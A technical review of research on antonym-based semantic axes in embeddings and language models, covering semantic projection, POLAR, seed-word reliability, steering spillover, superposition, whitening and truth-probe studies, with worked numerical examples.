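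The raters agreed closely, so disagreement among them does not explain the weak results. When the researchers split them into two halves, the halves' average ratings typically correlated at 0.94. In the 32 tests where the axis did significantly better than chance, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, so the successes don't depend on a few extreme items such as *whale* and *mouse*. Hidden states from BERT, an early language model, did no better, with a median correlation of 0.42 across all the tests.

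### Rewriting a word as a list of opposites

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, used 1,468 antonym pairs at once. Their method replaces a word's vector with a list of scores, one for each pair. Let each row of a matrix D be the difference between the vectors of two antonyms, and let W be the vector of the word. The method looks for scores E such that

DᵀE = W, which gives E = (Dᵀ)⁺W

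where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. If no exact solution exists, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest one, and if there are many, it gives the one with the smallest scores. In other words, E is a recipe for building the word out of differences between opposites.

Mathew and colleagues illustrate this with *Alaska* and two pairs, *cold*–*hot* and *hard*–*soft*. With invented numbers, let *cold* − *hot* be (2, 0), *hard* − *soft* be (1, 1) and *Alaska* be (3, −1). The only combination that works is

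2 × (2, 0) − 1 × (1, 1) = (3, −1)

so *Alaska* scores 2 towards *cold* and 1 towards *soft*. Semantic projection would put it on the other side of the second axis, because its projection onto *hard* − *soft* is (3 − 1)/√2, or 1.41 towards *hard*. The results differ because the *hard*–*soft* axis leans towards *cold*, and POLAR has already counted Alaska's coldness under *cold*–*hot*. A POLAR score therefore depends on which other pairs are in the set. If we add *freezing*–*boiling* and it also has the difference (2, 0), the pseudo-inverse splits the coldness between the two pairs and *Alaska* scores only 1 on each.

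The new vectors worked about as well as the old ones in most applications. A classifier that sorted news articles into baseball and hockey was 95.1% accurate with GloVe's vectors both before and after the change, while accuracy on word analogies fell from 75.1% to 72.7%. Mathew and colleagues correctly conclude that they can make embeddings interpretable without losing much performance, but little can be learned about opposites from this result, because GloVe's vectors have 300 numbers and 1,468 sufficiently varied directions are more than enough to reconstruct them. Differences between unrelated words, such as *table* and *Tuesday*, would preserve the information too. The method fails when the number of pairs is close to 300, because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

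A more informative test compared POLAR's rankings with human judgments. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw ten antonym pairs and chose the five that best described the word. Five of the pairs were those with the word's largest POLAR scores, and the other five were drawn at random from the bottom half of the ranking. The annotators' top choice was among POLAR's five 87.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All five choices matched POLAR's for only 8.6% of words, but the annotators themselves agreed on only 2.4 of the five pairs on average.

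The pairs often make odd scales. The top five for *phone* include *ear*–*eye*, and those for *apple* include *company*–*loneliness*. A phone is closely related to ears but isn't the opposite of an eye, and Apple is a company but isn't the opposite of loneliness. In these cases, only one end of the pair seems to describe the word, so the axis works like a one-sided dimension.

Fixed vectors also cannot separate the senses of a word such as *right*. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) draws axes between senses instead. It uses 1,763 pairs of opposed senses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. To represent each sense, it runs WordNet's example sentences for that sense through BERT and averages the word's hidden states. *Black*–*white* has one axis for colour and another for ethnicity. *Coal* and *milk* are far apart on the colour axis but near zero on the ethnicity axis.

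Engler and colleagues subtract the average word's score from every word's score, so zero here does not necessarily mean halfway between the opposites. Performance again changed little on most tasks, though the score for judging how similar two sentences are fell from 89.0 to 84.2. As before, the axes can preserve the hidden states because there are more axes (1,763) than numbers in each of BERT's hidden states (768).

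### How much depends on the seed words

Researchers call the words that define an axis its seed words, and the axis depends heavily on which ones they choose. Grand and colleagues averaged nine differences for each feature because single differences were unreliable. The cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.533, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. Reusing the same six words across the nine differences inflates this figure. Six words that were all equally similar to one another, with no scale running through them, would give a cosine of 0.43.

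Boutyline and Johnston (2023) compared several ways of checking seed words. The best predictor of an axis's accuracy was how parallel its word pairs' vector differences were. The tutorial *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, for the text-analysis package text2map, applies their measure to eight pairs that sociologists had used for a *soft*–*hard* axis. The pair *soft*–*hard* scores 0.297, but *delicate*–*dense* scores −0.004, so its vector difference has almost nothing in common with the others.

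To repair such a pair, Boutyline and Johnston try about 100,000 words in place of *delicate*, keep the 100 that give the highest scores and choose among them by hand. Choosing by hand is essential because a pair can score well without expressing the intended contrast. When the tutorial demonstrates the method with 100 random words, the highest-scoring pair is *vomitous*–*dense*, at 0.057. It scores higher than *delicate*–*dense* but doesn't contrast soft with hard. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reliability measure, meant to work for any kind of relation.

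Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, correct the axis with human ratings. They reused the ratings from Grand and colleagues and looked for a direction along which the words' positions match them. With ratings alone, the method put only 54% of pairs in the right order when tested on new words. A direction in GloVe's space has 300 adjustable numbers and each category has at most 50 rated items, so the method could fit the ratings perfectly even after the researchers shuffled them among the words.

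The best method also keeps the direction close to the seed axis and treats the seed words as extra items with extreme ratings. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 64% for the seed axis. The gain averaged 27 points in the fifth of tests where the seed axis had done worst, and less than 2 points in the fifth where it had done best. In one test on animal size, the seed axis ranked *ant* above *dog* and *seal*, just below *whale*. The corrected axis placed it between *hamster* and *crow*.

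Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which compares each new word with the training words as well as with other new words. Suppose a model reproduces the training ratings exactly and rates every new word as average. It gets a comparison with a training word wrong only if the training word's rating lies between the average and the new word's true rating, which happens about a quarter of the time. The model could therefore get about 75% of these comparisons right without any information about the new words. These comparisons make up most of the total, and the seed axis does not have this advantage.

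The prediction errors are more informative. Always guessing the average rating would give a squared error of about 1, since the ratings are standardised. The corrected axis had a typical error of 0.7 on new words with GloVe, which is better than guessing the average, but 2.0 with BERT's hidden states, which is worse.

### What the method builds in

The main objection to all these studies is that they are circular. An axis drawn between two opposite words has opposites at its ends by construction, and every other word falls somewhere on it, whether or not the model organises words along it.

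*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (Bux, Rios and colleagues, 2026) compares six vision-language encoders, which are models that represent images and text in the same space. Each encoder ranked 4,950 plain grey 3D objects, such as chairs and jars, along axes drawn between adjectives. Rankings from different encoders had an average correlation of 0.44 for geometric pairs such as *tall*–*short* and 0.36 for impressions such as *elegant*–*messy*. Even for irrelevant pairs such as *loud*–*quiet*, the average correlation was 0.14, compared with about zero for random directions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an axis means what its name suggests. The study did not compare the rankings with human judgments.

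The human ratings can have the same bias, since Grand and colleagues, like Osgood, had people rate things between two opposites. They labelled the ends of their slider with the same words that defined the axis. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a paper on racial bias in embeddings, similarly objects that subtracting one pole from the other assumes the two are symmetrical and equally informative.

The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that a purely circular method would always match independent ratings, but these axes sometimes do not. The axis for the cost of cities failed completely, although it was built the same way as the successful ones. Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that embeddings match survey data fairly closely on average across 17 dimensions of social meaning, but much better for some, such as gender, than for others, such as race.

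This reply rebuts the objection that the results are empty, but it doesn't establish whether the dimension has two opposite poles. A one-sided dimension with small things near zero could also match the size ratings.

Grand and colleagues tested whether both ends are necessary. When they projected words onto one end alone, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation with the ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports the two ends separately, with a correlation of 0.18 for the end that means more of the quality and 0 for the end that means less.

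A one-sided dimension can also produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't establish polarity. Suppose the second coordinate of each vector measures size, starting from zero, and the first measures something unrelated that most words share. Let *big* be (5, 2), *small* (5, 0), *whale* (1, 3) and *mouse* (4, 1). The dot product with *big* is 11 for *whale* and 22 for *mouse*, which wrongly ranks *mouse* as larger. The difference *big* − *small* is (0, 2), and its dot product is 6 with *whale* and 2 with *mouse*, which is the right order. Subtracting *small* helps only by removing the shared first coordinate, because the size coordinate of *small* is zero.

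When Bux and colleagues used single adjectives instead of differences between opposites, the gap in agreement between the impressions and the irrelevant axes shrank from 0.23 to 0.06. They attribute this to a large component that almost all word vectors share. A simple check would be to subtract the average adjective vector from *big* instead of subtracting *small*. If the resulting axis predicts ratings equally well, the opposite is unnecessary.

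Words from the middle of a scale would allow a more direct test. If size is a single two-sided axis, *medium* − *small* and *big* − *medium* should point the same way. If bigness and smallness are separate one-sided dimensions, the two differences should be closer to perpendicular. The test would need many such triples, because anything peculiar to *medium* also makes the two differences less aligned.

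### Whether opposition has a direction of its own

Each pair of opposites can define an axis even if a model's embeddings have no direction for opposition in general. If they had one, *hot* and *cold* would differ along the same line as *good* and *bad*, and the embeddings would mark the two words in each pair as opposites as well as related.

Embeddings may not seem suited to axes between opposite words, because antonyms occur in similar contexts. *Hot* and *cold* can both describe soup, for example, and models that learn from context tend to give such words similar vectors. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) describes this problem and builds its axes from BERT's hidden states in a way that reduces it.

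Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, looked for a general direction that separates antonym pairs from synonym pairs in five embedding models, from word2vec to two recent ones from OpenAI. Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and trained classifiers to tell from the difference which kind of pair it was. Logistic regression, which can only use a single direction, was 46.5% to 52.3% accurate, about the same as guessing. A small neural network was 63.5% to 84.6% accurate. In these tests, no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. When words could recur, the network's accuracy with word2vec rose from 65% to 81%, so some of its accuracy there probably came from memorizing individual words.

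Logistic regression could have failed even if all antonyms differed along one line. Suppose *hot* − *cold* falls at 3 on that line and synonym pairs fall near 0. Reversing the pair gives *cold* − *hot*, at −3. If the order within pairs is arbitrary, antonyms lie on both sides of the synonyms and no single cut-off can separate them, although a neural network can learn to ignore the sign. Luisto does not say how the pairs were ordered.

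Comparing the axes with one another avoids this problem. Bux and colleagues measured the cosines between their axes for different impressions and ignored the sign, so the order of the words made no difference. The average was between 0.09 and 0.15, depending on the encoder, so the axes were close to perpendicular. If the axes had followed a common direction for opposition, the cosines would have been near 1. Grand and colleagues likewise found an average cosine of 0.095 between the word-pair differences for one feature and the axis for another.

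These results fit an explanation, which Luisto quotes from earlier research, that antonyms are alike in most respects and differ in a few that vary from pair to pair. For example, *hot* and *cold* differ in temperature, while *good* and *bad* differ in evaluation. A neural network can learn to detect different contrasts in different regions of the embedding space, which a single direction cannot do.

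## How the axes correlate and what steering one does to the others

Antonym axes for different qualities tend to be close to perpendicular in a language model, but two axes tend to point partly in the same direction when people's ratings on them go together. For example, people who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues found this pattern in token embeddings, and Kozlowski and Boutyline found it in hidden states. Both studies also found that moving a word along one axis changes how the model rates it on others.

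Many axes seem to share a few broad qualities, chiefly good versus bad. Finer qualities might be little more than mixtures of these, or they might add a lot of detail that the broad ones miss.

### The match with human ratings

Both studies use a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales between opposites. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. The words and 20 of the scales come from a 1958 study, whose scales were chosen to cover as much of the range of meaning as possible. Boutyline and Johnston added scales for social qualities, such as *free*–*unfree*.

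Kozlowski and colleagues analysed 301 of the words on 28 axes in Google's Gemma 3 family of models. The correlation between the words' positions on an axis and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed all 360 words on 32 axes in two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3 billion (3B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Their weakest correlations were above 0.3 and their strongest above 0.8.

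For each pair of axes, such as *soft*–*hard* and *kind*–*cruel*, the studies calculated the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales, the correlation between the words' projections on the two axes, and the cosine between the axes. The 28 scales make 378 pairs. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Across all the pairs, the cosines correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. The projection correlations correlated with the survey correlations at 0.82 for the surveyed words and at 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary.

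The usual objection that the result is circular is weaker here, because the way the axes are built doesn't make *soft*–*hard* align with *kind*–*cruel* unless their antonym lists share words. If *gentle*–*harsh* appeared in both lists, that overlap alone would make the two axes partly align.

Directions can look much more similar when they are built from the same material. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. The directions for two emotions looked about a third less similar when they came from different speakers than when they came from the same ones.

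The correlation of 0.76 could also come mostly from the good–bad dimension. If evaluative axes overlap with one another and the rest do not, in both the model and people's ratings, the correlation will be high even if the two have nothing else in common. Recomputing it after removing the good–bad component from both sets would show how much of it remains.

### How many components the axes share

Both studies used principal component analysis to find out how far a few directions can stand in for all the axes. They applied it to different things, and the results look inconsistent at first:

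| What the analysis covers | Model | Share of variance in the first three components | Share if nothing overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word projections, token embeddings | Gemma 3 | 40–55% | 10.7% |
| Word projections, hidden states | Llama 3B and 70B | over 70% | 9.4% |
| The axes themselves, hidden states | Llama 3B | over 45% | 9.4% |
| The axes themselves, hidden states | Llama 70B | over 33% | 9.4% |

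Projections share more variance than the axes do because they also depend on how the words are spread out. For example, axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so an analysis of the axes gives two equal components of 50%. But if the words' two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the projections on these axes correlate at 0.8, and their first component captures 90% of the variance. The figure of over 70% therefore reflects both the axes and the choice of 360 words.

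Some of that shared spread may have little to do with the qualities on the scales. For example, if hidden states differ a lot between common and rare words, and every axis points slightly along that difference, all the projections will share it. The analysis of the axes themselves is less affected by this problem, so 45% and 33% are the safer figures. The figure for the 70B model may be lower because of its size, but Kozlowski and Boutyline also used different relative depths, taking hidden states from halfway through the layers of the 70B model and 30% of the way through those of the 3B model.

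In both the survey and Gemma's token embeddings, the first component is clearly Evaluation, with *good*–*bad* among its strongest scales. The survey's second component contrasts *lazy* and *soft* with *sword* and *army*, which looks like Osgood's Potency. Gemma's second component, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", instead contrasts *plain* and *slow* with *spicy* and *charming*, and its strongest axes are *blank*–*colorful* and *bland*–*savory*. The third component is close to Activity in both.

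With hidden states, again only the first component corresponds closely to its human counterpart. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which rotates each set of three components to find the combinations that correlate most strongly. After rotation, all three dimensions correlated highly with the survey. This is unlikely to be chance, because unrelated data of this size would give squared correlations of only about 0.1 on average.

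A mismatch that disappears after rotation is common when two components explain similar amounts of variance. If the second and third components each explain 8%, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane fits the data about equally well, and a small change in the sample can rotate the components by 45 degrees. The models and the survey seem to share a three-dimensional space, but not the same Potency and Activity axes within it. Potency and Activity are better treated as one convenient way to describe the space than as dimensions that the model represents separately.

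### Moving a word and measuring the spillover

The steering experiments test whether these overlaps affect what a model does. Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma which of two antonyms, such as *kind* and *cruel*, it associated more with a word. They took the probability of each answer, scaled the two to sum to 1, and averaged over ten antonym pairs in both orders. Then they moved the word's token embedding along a different axis, by 0.35 of the embedding's length, and rescaled it to its original length. If the axis is perpendicular to the word's vector, this turns the vector by about 19 degrees. In their example, moving *winter* towards *beautiful* also makes the model more likely to call it kind.

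Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the hidden state w at one layer:

w′ = w + α‖w‖f̂

Here f̂ is the axis scaled to length 1, ‖w‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α is 0.33. They changed the hidden states only at the two places in the prompt where the word appeared, not at the position that produces the answer, so the steering could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the word.

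In both studies, the spillover from steering one axis onto a second scale followed the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, the spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The relationship also held in the larger models.

Simple geometry predicts this result. Moving a word 0.33‖w‖ along one axis also moves it along a second axis by 0.33‖w‖ times the cosine between them. If the cosine is 0.3, the word moves about 0.1‖w‖ along the second axis. As long as the model reads kindness from roughly the direction of the *kind*–*cruel* axis, steering along an overlapping axis will also affect kindness, whether the overlap is meaningful or accidental. The experiments are good evidence that the model uses these directions, but they can't show why the directions overlap.

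One could learn more by steering along only the part of *beautiful*–*ugly* that is perpendicular to *kind*–*cruel*. If the model still rated the word as kinder, its later layers would have to connect beauty with kindness in a way that doesn't depend on the overlap between the two axes.

Like Osgood's rating form, the experiments cannot test polarity, because the model has to choose between two opposites. In the Gemma study, the two probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of *kind* lowers that of *cruel* by the same amount.

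#### Why the effects are smaller in the large model

Spillover was much weaker in the 70B Llama model than in the 3B one, but steering also had about ten times less effect on the scale it was meant to change. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't by itself show that the large model separates the qualities more. For example, if steering moved the target scale by 20 points and another scale by 6 in the small model, and by 2 points and 0.6 in the large one, spillover would be ten times smaller in the large model but still 30% of the intended effect in both.

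*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a "net steering effect", the effect on the target minus the spillover. This is more informative than the target effect alone, but it also shrinks when all steering becomes weaker. In the invented example, it falls from 14 points to 1.4 even though the steering is just as selective. A ratio is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes.

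Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the weak effects to the large model's resilience to steering. The depth of the intervention may also contribute. By the middle of the 70B model, earlier layers may already have copied information about the word to other positions in the prompt, which the steering does not reach. The intervention in the 3B model came earlier, so less copying could have happened by then.

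Measuring effects in probabilities may be another reason for the tenfold gap between the 3B and 70B Llama models. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that many spillovers in the smaller of two Qwen3 models seemed close to zero because its original answers were nearly certain. The cluster at zero disappeared when they measured changes in logits instead. If the 70B Llama model also answers with more certainty than the 3B one, some of the gap comes from the choice of units.

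### Interference or meaning

One explanation for overlap is that it lets a model fit more directions into the same space. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features (properties of the input that a network can represent as directions) into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which the researchers call superposition.

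A network with two dimensions could point five features at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.31, so when one feature is active at a strength of 1, its neighbours appear to be active at 0.31. The network can filter out this false signal, called interference, by subtracting a constant from every value and setting negative results to zero.

Superposition can also place features in opposite directions when their meanings aren't opposite. Some of the networks stored two features in exactly opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). When one was active, the other received a negative value, which the network set to zero. This negative interference was especially likely between features that never occurred together. Finding two qualities in opposite directions is thus weak evidence that the model represents them as two ends of a scale.

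When two features tended to occur together, the networks kept them perpendicular if there was room and placed them close together if there was less. With even less room, the networks stored only the sum of the two, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference, (a − b)/√2. A model short of space could lose subdimensions in the same way and keep only the quality they have in common.

Kozlowski and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which overlap carries meaning. They cite a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically. If soft things are usually kind and the two directions overlap, whatever the model learns about soft things will partly carry over to kind ones. Kozlowski and colleagues add that an embedding with more than a thousand dimensions could easily hold their 28 axes without overlap.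 It could, but the embedding also has to represent a very large number of other features, so space may still be scarce.

The two explanations are compatible, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, demonstrate. They trained a network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text. It recovers each word's value as

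recovered value of word i = σ(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, wᵢ is the word's direction, the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a constant, and σ sets negative values to zero. The sum is the interference. If *December* and *Christmas* often occur together and their directions overlap, the presence of *December* raises the value for *Christmas*, which is usually correct.

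Overlap between words can help the network recover a word, as *Beatles* shows. The network could hardly recover *Beatles* when it was the only word present, but in real passages the network explained over half of the variation in whether the word appeared. Other words improved the recovery in 81% of the passages that contained *Beatles*. When those words appeared without *Beatles*, the overlap produced a false signal, which the constant and σ suppressed.

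Overlap also depended on the number of dimensions. Words formed clear clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The weaker clustering with more dimensions fits the lower overlap in the 70B model, though the difference in layers makes the comparison uncertain. The clusters may not strictly reflect meaning, because overlap in this network reflects which words occur together, and opposites may well occur together too.

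### Removing the overlap by whitening

Whitening rescales an embedding space so that words vary equally in every direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for whitening, starting from the fact that a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its directions.

The last step of a language model takes the dot product of a vector for the context with an output vector for each possible next word, and turns the results into probabilities. If the context is (3, 1) and a word is (1, 1), the dot product is 4. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every context by 3, the word becomes (3, 1), the context becomes (1, 1), and the dot product is still 4. All the predictions stay the same, but two word directions that were (1, 1) and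 (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

Park and colleagues need another principle to choose between these versions. They propose that two concepts should be perpendicular if they are "causally separable", meaning that each can change while the other stays the same. English–French and male–female qualify because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. The researchers also assume that such concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French gives little information about its gender. From this they derive a replacement for the dot product, called the causal inner product:

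⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is equivalent to whitening the space and then taking an ordinary dot product. In the example, if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) back into the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Other formulas also satisfy the principle, and Park and colleagues chose this one for its simplicity.

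The method was tested on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, although related ones, such as the four language pairs, overlapped. Steering along the male–female direction made *queen* more likely relative to *king*, but did not make *King* more likely relative to *king*. For concepts like gender and capitalisation, the method seems to work as intended.

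A pillow can be soft without being kind, so *soft*–*hard* and *kind*–*cruel* can vary separately, but they are correlated across many words. This correlation violates the assumption behind the formula. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the models' token embeddings, the average correlation between projections and human ratings fell by about 20% (for example, from 0.5 to 0.4). They conclude that the overlaps between axes reflect meaning and that removing them distorts the axes.

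The drop supports their conclusion, but whitening removes overlap and also stretches every direction in which words hardly vary. A direction with a variance of 0.01 is stretched tenfold, along with any noise in it, which could also lower the correlation with the ratings. A cleaner experiment would make only the 28 axes perpendicular to one another and leave the rest of the space unchanged. If the agreement still fell by 20%, noise in the other directions could not be the cause.

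Whitening also makes almost everything look separate. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique of this research, applied it to nonsense categories, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *submarine*. The nonsense categories came out almost as perpendicular as real ones, and so did categories in a random, untrained matrix. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that such results weaken the evidence from perpendicular concepts. It adds that the theory covers only a model's final layer, whereas Kozlowski and Boutyline worked with earlier layers.

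In the critique's emotion example, words for joy score near zero on a sadness direction after whitening. The critique objects that opposites should have negative scores, but this assumes that joy and sadness are the ends of one two-sided axis. If they are two one-sided dimensions, words for joy should score near zero on the sadness direction because they contain no sadness. However, the nonsense categories give the same result, so the near-zero scores are not evidence for one-sided dimensions either.

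### Whether perpendicular axes are a fair baseline

Both Kozlowski studies compare their results with a model whose axes are all perpendicular. Real data would never quite reach this baseline, because even if 28 scales were unrelated, chance correlations across 301 words would raise the first component from 3.6% of the variance to about 6%. That increase is far too small to explain the results, but the cosines between axes need a more careful comparison.

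Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the cosines between them have a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. Cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 are very large by comparison.

Words do not fill the space evenly, however. If most of their variation were spread equally over just 100 directions, the differences between randomly chosen words would act like random vectors in 100 dimensions, and their cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 would be ordinary, but 0.3 would still be unusual. Researchers could measure the real baseline by building axes from randomly paired words. The correlation of 0.76 with the survey is more convincing than any single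 cosine, because random overlaps would not be expected to follow human associations.

The comparison also needs an upper limit, because two axes built from different words for the same quality will not match perfectly. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports a cosine of 0.60 between its directions for anger and surprise, but two anger directions built from different speakers had a cosine of only 0.65. The 0.60 is therefore weak evidence that the model separates the two emotions. Sadness was more distinct, because the cosine between its two versions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

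The same check would work for antonym axes. One could split the ten word pairs for each quality into two groups of five and build an axis from each group. If axes from the same list had a cosine of 0.5, and axes from different lists had a cosine of 0.3, the underlying directions would have a cosine of about 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The published cosines may therefore understate how much the qualities have in common.

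### Room for subdimensions

Three components can capture a large share of the variance without making the other qualities redundant. For example, if each of 32 axes consists of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one shared by all the axes and one unique to that axis, then every pair of axes has a cosine of 0.5. The first component captures 52% of the variance, and the other 31 capture about 1.6% each. Those percentages could suggest that one quality dominates and the rest are noise, even though half of each axis's variance is unique to that axis.

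As in Osgood's studies, the percentages also depend on which scales the researchers include, and an analysis of 32 axes can't detect a quality that none of them measures. The fact that a few components explain much of the variation among these axes therefore doesn't limit how many qualities the whole embedding can represent.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) calls for similar caution. It examines hidden states in 11 models across six scientific topics and finds that high-level semantic information lies in low-dimensional subspaces where flat boundaries can separate the topics, especially in deeper layers. But the centres of six groups never span more than five dimensions, so a small subspace may be enough to tell the topics apart while finer differences within each topic lie elsewhere.

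In the 3B Llama model, up to 55% of the variance in the axes lies outside the first three components. Some of it must be noise from the particular antonyms in each list, and some may be real detail, such as the difference between being soft and being good. To separate the two, one could remove what the first three components explain from both the words' projections and the human ratings, then correlate what is left. If the remaining *soft*–*hard* scores still agreed with the remaining human ratings of softness, the embedding would contain information about softness that the three components don't capture.

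## What probes find about polarity, negation and truth

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false, whereas researchers build antonym axes from opposite words they pick by hand. In this research, "polarity" can mean the contrast between opposite words, as in *passed* and *failed*, or between affirmed and negated sentences, as in "She passed" and "She did not pass".

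Truth is the clearest case of a dimension that needs two directions once negated sentences are included. In simple factual sentences, one direction separates true from false the same way with or without *not*, while the other separates them the opposite way when *not* appears.

### What a successful probe shows

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical linear probe:

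P(true) = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is a sentence's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state in the training data, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts. The probe gives a probability of 50% if the dot product is 0 and 88% if it is 2. The weights form a direction, and the probe ranks sentences by their projection onto it.

A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the sentences well but scores the false ones higher.

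A high AUC shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that this information lies along one two-sided axis, because a linear probe for two classes always returns a single direction. Like an antonym axis, that direction can separate *love* from *grief* even if positive and negative emotion are two one-sided dimensions.

A high AUC also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest text in every domain they tested. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along it lowered the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by about 7%. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the odds by about 5% on average. These effects are small, but they show that the direction that separates honest from dishonest text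 across the most domains isn't necessarily the most useful one for changing the model's answers.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. It has thousands of weights, so with few examples it can fit arbitrary labels, much as Erk and Apidianaki's method could fit shuffled ratings. To measure this risk with a control task, the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label the same in the training and test sentences, and trains a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first may have memorised words too.

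Vicidomini (2026) ran a related check in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of 14 small models, by randomly swapping the labels "true" and "false" within pairs of sentences and repeating the analysis 200 times. The AUC was 0.938 with the real labels and averaged 0.588 with the shuffled ones. The shuffled average was above 0.5 because the analysis picks the best of 29 layers, and one of them usually scores above 0.5 by chance.

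### Swapping polarity inside a model

Interventions test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The models had to decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined from the assumption.

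Let p be +1 for an affirmed sentence and −1 for a negated one. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when the product of their p values is +1 and false when it is −1. In the example, −1 × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If the sentences describe different events, the answer is "cannot be determined" whatever their polarity.

Doan and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and replaced part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of the other:

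h_new = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The matrix B defines a subspace. Training adjusts B, but not the model, so that this subspace carries one piece of information, such as the claim's polarity. For example, if the subspace is the first coordinate, the swap replaces the first coordinate of the base state with that of the source state, so a base state of (1, 5) and a source state of (−1, 3) give (−1, 5). If the model uses this subspace to determine the claim's polarity, the swap should reverse its answer even though the words of the base prompt stay the same.

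On the hardest of several controls, swapping the claim's polarity gave the predicted answer 88.1% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini. Swapping the assumption's polarity gave it 70.2% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 68.3% in Phi-4 Mini. One control used a source prompt that reversed the polarity of both sentences. This leaves the correct answer unchanged, so swapping a subspace that carried only the source prompt's answer would have no effect, while swapping one that carried the claim's polarity would reverse the answer.

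The experiment is good evidence that both models use polarity on this task, though the researchers chose models that could already do the task. Four of the seven models they tried were less than 60% accurate when the events didn't match. The swapped subspaces also had 64 dimensions each, so polarity may not be a single axis inside them. Doan and colleagues add that a swap can succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

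### Eight coordinates for "polarity"

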